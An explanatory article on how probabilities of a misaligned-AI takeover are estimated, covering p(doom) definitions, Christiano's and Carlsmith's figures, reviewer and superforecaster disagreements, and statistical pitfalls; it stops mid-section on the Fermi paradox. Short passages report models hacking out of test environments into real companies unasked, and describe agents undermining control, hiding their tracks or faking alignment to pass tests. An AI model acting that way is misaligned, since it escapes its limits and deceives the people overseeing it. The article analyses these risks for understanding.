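# How likely is a takeover by a misaligned AI? How the estimates are made and what they depend on

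## What is being estimated

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. Researchers, executives and forecasters have published probabilities for this and for related events, such as human extinction. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions.

The numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders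 warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many readers took Hubinger's for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of it could be "PR and marketing", GDN Online reported.

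Hubinger named an outcome (all humans die), a cause (AI), a deadline (a decade, so roughly September 2036) and a minimum probability (10%). The outcome excludes a future in which AI systems rule over a surviving human population, as well as a disaster that kills seven billion people and spares the rest. The deadline is later than Coxon's, since "the end of the decade" normally means 2030. Because 10% is a minimum, probabilities of 11% and 70% would both be consistent with his statement.

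In a BBC report that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and worried about systems that might soon improve themselves, but he did not spell out how AI would attack humanity. His job, and his remark that Anthropic has no plan to align a superintelligence, suggest that he had misaligned systems in mind. Taken literally, though, his words also cover a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a plague. This makes it hard to infer the probability of a takeover from his figure for extinction. The probability of a takeover by 2036 could be well above that figure if takeovers often leave survivors, or below it if much of the extinction risk comes from people who use AI to make weapons.

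### Misaligned AI and decisive strategic advantage

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this danger from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and from systemic risk, in which harm that no one intended arises from the way AI fits into society.

The best-known version of the worry about misaligned AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that human survival would depend on the actions of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, just as the survival of gorillas depends on the actions of humans. Such a machine might reach what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages high enough for "complete world domination". According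 to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require far more than the power to destroy. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

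A capable planner with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire resources and keep people from interfering, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Money, computers and influence help with nearly any goal, and a system that people can switch off or retrain may never reach its goal. Current training may produce such misaligned goals. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, or "reward". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that this training could lead agents to undermine human control, gather resources and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that were merely correlated with reward.

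Christiano thinks that recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies unasked. This is good evidence that AI systems will exceed the limits set for them, but much weaker evidence that they seek lasting power. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds that an AI that turns on its makers might seek only room to act on its own and safety from stronger AIs, rather than control of the world.

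### Four events under one name

People in the field reduce all this to "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI causes some kind of catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Press reports set the numbers side by side. Axios, for example, printed the 10–20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gave for extinction next to the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly". These estimates are for different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show which man is more worried.

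It helps to distinguish four events. The first is a takeover by one system, in which a single AI holds a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. The second is a takeover by many systems, in which AIs together control the world though none could dominate alone. The line between these two is not always sharp. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) recounts a scenario of Christiano's in which billions of copies of superhuman AIs seize the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Whether this is a takeover by one system or by many depends on how far the copies act as a single agent.

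Extinction is a separate event from both. Misaligned AIs might take over and leave people alive. People might also die out with no AI in charge. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence confers raw power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. An AI that destroyed humanity and was itself destroyed in the process would not have taken over.

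The broadest event estimated is existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. It includes lasting AI takeovers and human dictatorships that AI makes permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential only if humanity could never recover its full potential. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of power that is enough to threaten a catastrophe but may fall well short of world domination.

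If takeovers are permanent, the events nest like this:

- P(AI takeover) = P(takeover by one system) + P(takeover by many systems)
- P(AI takeover) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)
- P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe)

An AI takeover and human extinction could happen together, but either could also happen without the other, so a person can consistently think either one is more likely.

### One person's numbers

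Christiano published a breakdown of his probabilities in 2023, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces it in full. He has since given new figures, some in his September 2026 statement and others in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). "Powerful AI" in the table means AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Date | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability |
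| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that humans built | none stated | 15% |
| 2023 | Any AI takeover | none stated | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die because of a takeover | within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| 2023 | Most humans die, with or without a takeover | within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
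| Sept 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | within 1 year | 4% |
| Sept 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | within 3 years | 15% |
| Nov 2026 | AIs take over or disempower humanity | within 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Nov 2026 | AIs take over or disempower humanity | within 1 year, if developers go full speed ahead | "significantly more than" 10% |

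Each of these estimates is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event is about as confident in it as in drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. These probabilities can't be measured as frequencies because there are no past takeovers to count. Christiano called his 2023 numbers best guesses, told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Scribner quotes this remark beside Hinton's own estimate of 10–20%.

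In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance that AI systems take over. This includes a 15% chance of takeover by systems that humans built and a 7% chance of a later takeover by smarter systems that AI built. He estimated an 11% chance of a takeover in which most humans die, and a further 9% chance that most humans die without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war. He gave another 15% chance that humanity ruins its prospects some other way, such as a permanent dystopia, which brings the total chance of a bad outcome to 46%. His p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether "doom" means a takeover that kills most humans, the death of most humans with or without a takeover, any takeover, or any of these bad outcomes.

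A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It equals the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. Christiano's chance that most humans die, given a takeover, is therefore 11 / 22, or 50% (slightly more if some of the deaths come after the ten-year mark). The 46% is also conditional, because it covers the ten years after powerful AI first exists and doesn't include the chance that such AI arrives by a given date, or at all. If someone accepts the 46% and thinks there is a 60% chance of powerful AI by 2036, the chance that such AI arrives by then and humanity has wrecked its future within ten years of the arrival is 0.60 × 0.46, or about 28%. With a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2036, the result is about 9%.

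The 2026 figures are for periods of calendar time, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2023 ones. The estimate for the coming year also rose from 4% in September to something like 10% in November. New evidence probably explains part of the rise. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But he said "more like 10% than 1%", which is less definite than the headline's "about 10%". His wording chooses between orders of magnitude, and 4% would fit it too, because it is a factor of 2.5 from 10% and a factor of 4 from 1%.

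In the same interview he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. Dividing the 10% by this one third does not give a valid estimate of about 30% for takeover given superintelligence, because the one third assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% also averages over futures in which they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if the world presses ahead as fast as it can, this time with no deadline.

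Expected loss is the size of each possible loss times its probability, summed over the possibilities. Christiano said his 20% probability that most humans die was also fairly close to the average share of humanity he expected to be killed. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, an average over futures in which nearly everyone dies and the larger number in which few or none do. Counting deaths also ignores the 11 futures in which AI takes over and most people live. The size of the loss in those futures depends on what human control of the future is worth.

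### The general form

For takeover by a single misaligned system, the estimate breaks into four factors:

P(takeover) = P(built) × P(misaligned | built) × P(advantage | built, misaligned) × P(control fails | built, misaligned, advantage)

"Built" means someone builds a sufficiently capable system by a stated date. "Misaligned" means the system has goals its makers would reject and seeks power to achieve them. "Advantage" means it could gain decisive strategic advantage if nobody stopped it, and "control fails" means nobody stops it. Multiplying made-up probabilities of 80%, 50%, 40% and 50% for these four conditions gives an 8% probability of takeover.

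Each factor is estimated under specific conditions. The last one concerns supervision of a system that is already misaligned, seeking power and capable of dominating the world, so someone who estimates it from how well companies supervise today's chatbots will put it too low.

Many of the public statements are claims about one or two factors. Hubinger's remark that present models pose little risk is mostly about capability, because nobody has yet built the system in question. Christiano's one third is a value for the first factor, with a deadline of one year and no slowdown. According to Patel's summary, he also thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which bears on the second and fourth factors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) makes a conditional claim, that smarter-than-human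 AI would result in "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers built it this decade. Anyone who holds that view and expects the catastrophe to be a takeover puts the last three factors close to 1, so their overall estimate depends mainly on the first.

Other writers divide the chain into different steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then sort the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, uses six premises. The multiplication is a rule of probability theory and holds however finely one divides the steps, so all the disagreement is about the inputs. But the product includes only takeovers that pass through every step. A takeover by many systems, none of which could dominate alone, needs a separate term added to the product.

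## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070. His chain ends with humans losing power to one AI system or to many, so it needs no separate term for takeovers by many systems. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

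The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The model is good enough for the system to predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it stopped people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it isn't an APS system.

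This bar is lower than superintelligence. An APS system may be worse than people at many things and may consist of many smaller programs working together. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose and warned that some systems above it might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

### The six premises

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable to build by 2070. He spent little time on this premise and relied on other people's forecasts. One came from a model by Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolated from trends in machine learning and put the chance of "transformative AI" by the same date at more than 65%.

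He put the probability of strong incentives to build them at 80%. Planning and strategic awareness help with many of the jobs people want done, and they might also emerge from training without anyone asking for them. The other 20% mostly covers a future in which collections of specialised programs do the work. This brings the running product to 52%.

The third premise is that it would be much harder to build an APS system that won't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets than to build one that will, but that still looks attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult because developers select systems for measurable behaviour and don't directly control or understand their objectives. But training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, tests would expose many bad systems, and the threat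 of regulation and liability would deter some companies. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 21%.

The next step is that some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability. If aligned systems are much harder to build and the incentives are strong, he expected less careful developers to deploy their systems anyway and their rivals to follow. But smaller failures might come first and prompt a response, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster of this size. Multiplying the probabilities up to this step gives 13.5%.

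He gave a 40% chance that the damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of practically all humans. People would probably react to a trillion-dollar disaster with recalls, bans and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and others to build fewer reactors. But a world that had already let things go that far would be in a bad position to recover. Multiplying his estimates so far gives a 5.4% probability of a takeover, as defined in the previous section.

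The last premise is that this loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith took to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He gave it 95%, and admitted that he hadn't thought about it much. The exceptions are futures in which the AIs turn out to want something good. The full product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

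Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises doesn't hold. He had limited confidence in the result. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, though sampling from distributions narrowed this range somewhat. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

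In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without revising the individual premises in the text. Raising the disempowerment premise alone from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, and he had told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining the company to work on the character of its model Claude. He also put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. That estimate covers more than the 2021 one and has no 2070 deadline, so it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind since 2022.

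Carlsmith's estimates for the first two premises are the most out of date. Developers now sell AI agents, and Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance within a year if nobody slows down. If both premises are treated as settled, Carlsmith's other four figures give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. Even that is probably too low by his own reasoning. He was hopeful about alignment partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and APS systems that arrive in the 2020s leave far less time.

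### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. It published reviews from twelve of them, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Six were at 2% or below and six at 3.5% or above. Separately, in the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3% overall. He raised this to 4% after deciding that his probability for the damage premise was too low.

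Two similar totals can rest on very different beliefs. The philosopher David Wallace estimated 2%, largely because he thought there was only a 10% chance of APS systems being feasible by 2070. His probabilities for incentives, alignment, damage and disempowerment multiply to 17%. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, estimated 0.4%, and this would rise to only 1.35% if APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070. He gave 15% to alignment difficulty because he thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Recent progress in AI is strong evidence against Wallace's 10% but much weaker evidence against Garfinkel's 15%, so Garfinkel's low estimate has held up better.

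Eli Lifland, a forecaster, put the probability at 30%. He gave the same answers as Carlsmith for the first and last premises, so the nearly sixfold difference comes from the four in between: 90% for incentives, 75% for alignment difficulty, 90% for damage and 80% for disempowerment. He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to ask whether a particular system would get out of control, when the harder requirement is that no developer anywhere deploys one that would.

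The highest estimate, 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and multiplied 85% for APS systems by 2070, 95% for alignment being the harder task, and 95% for catastrophe given both. In his view, alignment only had to take longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, even if it wasn't extraordinarily difficult.

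Carlsmith and Soares's most useful disagreement is about warning shots, failures that do serious harm but leave people able to respond. Soares thought AI would quickly go from being able to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone, so such a failure might never happen. If it did, he expected governments to waste the warning. He pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicted that it wouldn't even end gain-of-function research worldwide, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

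Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he cited Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as much smaller disasters that had big effects on policy. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before being stopped, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but thought the first failure was unlikely to be both that deadly and stoppable. Their disagreement about the last steps therefore depends mostly on how suddenly AI becomes able to take over, and less on how governments would respond.

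### The superforecasters' figures

Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It says its contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment was worth $231,000. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where others joined in. They last updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

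The last column below shows what Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes if only one of his six figures is replaced by theirs.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's total after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
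| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, and replacing his figures for those with theirs would double his total to 10.3%. They gave much lower probabilities to the last three, and replacing only those figures instead would cut his total to 0.1%. Disempowerment makes the most difference, because their 5% is an eighth of his 40%. They apparently believed that people would probably build dangerous systems and then stop them.

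The figures for catastrophe reflect disagreement about values as well as facts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave this premise 50% in his own review, thought that the values of systems beyond human control might be only subtly wrong, or even better than ours. Carlsmith considered the question substantially ethical and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without this premise, the product is the probability of a takeover alone, which is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. That is a tenfold difference, compared with about twenty-five-fold when the premise is included.

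Swapping a single figure from one set of estimates into the other can mislead. The superforecasters' 25% for damage is conditional on alignment being much harder, which they gave a 58% chance and Carlsmith gave 40%. Their 58% may include milder versions of the problem than his 40% does, and milder versions would do less damage. If so, their 25% is lower partly because it covers those milder cases, and putting it into Carlsmith's chain exaggerates how much they disagree with him about the damage.

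The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their final answers for the probability that all six are true was 1%. The two figures need not match, because the 1% was not calculated from the six medians.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities of two steps. Ann gives the steps 50% and 10%, Bob gives them 10% and 50%, and Cat gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But Ann's and Bob's estimates each multiply to 5% and Cat's to 1%, so the median product is 5%. Forecasters who worry about different steps can agree on the total, but the step medians don't show which step worries each of them.

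A forecaster's overall answer may also differ from the product of their six answers. The survey asked participants whether theirs did, because of the concern that long chains give low numbers. Either effect, or both, could account for the fivefold gap. The superforecasters' first four medians and their 40% for catastrophe would give 1% only if the probability of disempowerment were 24%, nearly five times the 5% median in the table. That 5% is therefore an unreliable guide to what a typical superforecaster believed about the whole chain.

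They also gave, in response to differently worded questions, a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because it allows another 130 years for the catastrophe.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and doubted how far their record on short-range questions carried over to forecasts about 2070. He granted that their skill might lie in how they weigh considerations, which their written arguments wouldn't necessarily show. His disagreement with them was much like the one between experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

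### Do long chains give low answers?

Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his inputs. He accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying until the event looks unlikely. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an estimate from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. If the six stages were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 52%.

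Trump's winning the nomination doesn't by itself discredit the method, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The better criticism concerns how Silver probably chose his numbers. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing picture of Trump. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had already got through the earlier stages and was therefore a stronger candidate than Silver had believed.

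This mistake can be large. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a catastrophe requires three steps. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. The true probability is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5%. Conditioning each step on the earlier ones gives 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that goes wrong is evidence that AI is hard to control. Carlsmith suggested that fast progress and general incompetence in society's response might link his premises in this way.

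People may also hesitate to give such high conditional probabilities because they look overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 75%. This required something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Soares pointed out that if people drift towards 50% at each of *n* steps, the answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the results for six steps (1.6%) and three (12.5%). His three-premise version has probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, so using fewer steps did not raise his answer. This is a poor test of whether the number of steps matters, because he had chosen the figures to be consistent with the longer version.

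The reviews contain better evidence. Soares quickly assigned probabilities to all six premises and got 69%, compared with 77% when he used three. Garfinkel's answers multiplied to only 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of per cent, and he acknowledged that the long chain might have biased him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose median date for APS systems was 2030, gave six answers that multiply to 44% but put the overall probability at 65%. In all three cases, multiplying the six answers produced the lower number, by between a tenth and about four fifths.

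This shows that people's direct guesses differ from the estimates they get by multiplying steps, but not which are more accurate. The direct guesses may be too high. Farnam Street quotes a 1974 text by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which says that people overestimate the chance that several things all happen because they start from the probability of a single step and don't lower it enough. Writing the steps down and multiplying them corrects this error if the inputs are good.

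Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed things that must all go wrong, when it would be more natural to list the things that must go right. His *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) argues that any one of several conditions could bring catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts it with Carlsmith's report. In his review, Soares gave three example requirements for survival: at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers who take it seriously and competently. Moderate-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland similarly recommended starting from a "win condition", in which nobody is likely to deploy a dangerous system any more, and asking how likely the world is to reach it.

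A long list of requirements for survival biases the estimate against survival, just as a long list of requirements for catastrophe biases it against catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival when at least one condition fails is 30%, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or 46%. Lists of separate routes to ruin are just as sensitive to small errors. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of ruin, but at 2% each they give 18%.

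Carlsmith answered that an argument should include the steps an event really requires, and that some events require many. For example, the probability of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, just after winning the lottery, should be tiny. His own premises are mostly required steps. For power-seeking AI to take over, capable AI planners must exist, seek power against their makers' wishes and succeed. Strong incentives to build such systems aren't strictly necessary, because someone might build one out of curiosity. Alignment doesn't have to be hard either, because developers might botch an easy problem. Carlsmith doubted that these exceptions accounted for as much as half the total risk, so he thought including them would less than double his 5% estimate.

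If Carlsmith set the probability of each of his first five premises a tenth below its correct value, correcting them would raise the product to roughly 8.7%. Doubling that to account for routes that skip a premise gives 17%, which is more than three times his original answer but still far below Soares's 77%. If the first premise stays at 65%, the product can't exceed 65%, whatever the other five are. The multiple-stage fallacy is a good reason to distrust the difference between 5% and 15%, but reaching Soares's 77% requires different beliefs about when AI arrives and how it behaves.

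### How much of the 5% is takeover by a single system

Carlsmith did not divide his estimate between takeover by one system and by many. His disempowerment premise covers the combined effects of all misaligned systems, and he wrote that he was less focused than other authors on one actor dominating the world. He noted that chimpanzees have no say in what humans do with the world, even though no single human rules over them.

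The 5.4% probability of disempowerment is therefore an upper limit on Carlsmith's implied probability of a single-system takeover, at least among futures that meet his premises. How far below 5.4% that probability lies depends on how often one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he didn't estimate. If one system can do so in 20% of the futures with a trillion dollars of damage, and it disempowers humanity in 95% of those cases, the probability of a single-system takeover is 0.135 × 0.20 × 0.95, or 2.6%, almost half of the total. If one system can gain that advantage in only 5% of the futures with that much damage, the probability is 0.6%. His 40% for disempowerment is consistent with both cases, because takeovers by many systems can make up the rest.

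The share is presumably much higher for Soares. He reasons explicitly in terms of decisive strategic advantage, and he worries about a system that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, for instance by designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood. He thinks such a system would mainly need high-quality thinking. If he is right, the first system to cross the threshold could win before it had serious competitors, and the distinction between one system and many would make little difference to his total.

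## Adding uncertainty to the inputs

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a single probability, although he was far from sure of any of them. For the premise that alignment is much harder, he could have replaced his 40% with a distribution that has 40% in the middle and both 10% and 80% as plausible values. Such a distribution expresses second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a probability should be. When analysts put these distributions into Carlsmith's chain, the typical answer drops sharply. Most of the drop comes from the choice of average, so it is less reassuring than it seems.

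### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, makes the boldest claim for this method in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He asked 42 readers of forums that often discuss AI risk to give probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI. He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a program picked a respondent at random for each step separately, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers together.

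Multiplying the typical answers to the six steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, while the typical artificial forecast was 1.6%. About half of the 5,000 artificial forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates explained that one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result.

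According to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the essay won a $25,000 third prize, but the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates is right about how products behave, but if all 5,000 forecasts are equally likely to be right, his simulation implies a probability of catastrophe equal to their plain average, which is 9.65%, not 1.6%. The 5% of forecasts at or above 50% alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5 percentage points.

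### Why the median falls and the mean doesn't

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes how the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model. The project's researchers fitted a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' probability estimates for each premise. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. A logit can take any value but always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a bell curve fitted to logits never produces an impossible probability. For example, if the distribution for a premise has a median of 40% and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logit scale, the premise's probability has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between 13% and 75%.

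The model then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it draws a random value from each of the six distributions, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. The output is a distribution over probabilities of catastrophe. Its width reflects how much about a dozen reviewers disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, the researchers kept Carlsmith's own figures as the medians and gradually widened the distributions around them. With no spread, the result was his 5%. As the spread grew, the median of the simulated results fell to about 0.75%. The mean fell only slightly, and only because the researchers had fixed the median of each premise, which allowed its mean to change. If they had fixed the means instead, the mean of the product would have stayed the same.

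This follows from a rule for the mean of a product:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean, and cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities tend to be high or low together. If the quantities are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide their distributions are.

If two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of each other, the mean for each step is 50%. The product has a one-in-four chance of being 1%, a one-in-two chance of being 9% and a one-in-four chance of being 81%. Its mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50% with no uncertainty, but its median is 9%. More uncertainty makes low products more common and the rare high products higher, and these two effects cancel in the mean.

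The mean is the right figure for making a decision. If people faced many pairs of steps like these, both steps would happen in 25% of cases. An insurer who charged the median, 9 cents for each dollar of cover, would lose an average of 16 cents per dollar.

Bates replied that any single figure leaves out useful information. He compared the problem to owning a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. Suppose the owner learns that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all others have 1%. The average risk is still 10%, but the owner now knows to find out first who wired the house. Bates thought the most valuable question about AI was whether people could contain a system that was trying to disempower them.

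This is a good reason to study the distribution, though his survey can't show that research could remove the uncertainty. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because she thinks the outcome depends on luck, and the other because he thinks the problem is either easy or nearly hopeless and nobody yet knows which. Only the second respondent's uncertainty resembles the homeowner's.

Reversing the model's structure shows most clearly that the fall in the median isn't evidence of safety. Suppose we avoid catastrophe only if two things both go right, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of going right, again with equal probability. The median probability of survival is now 9%, so the median probability of catastrophe is 91%, compared with a mean of 75%. In this version, being less sure of the inputs seems to make the world more dangerous. In both versions, adding uncertainty leaves the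 mean unchanged and moves the median towards the outcome that doesn't depend on every step happening.

### Where the effect is real

Bates borrowed his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the universe is full of intelligent life and the lack of any sign of it. The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy.

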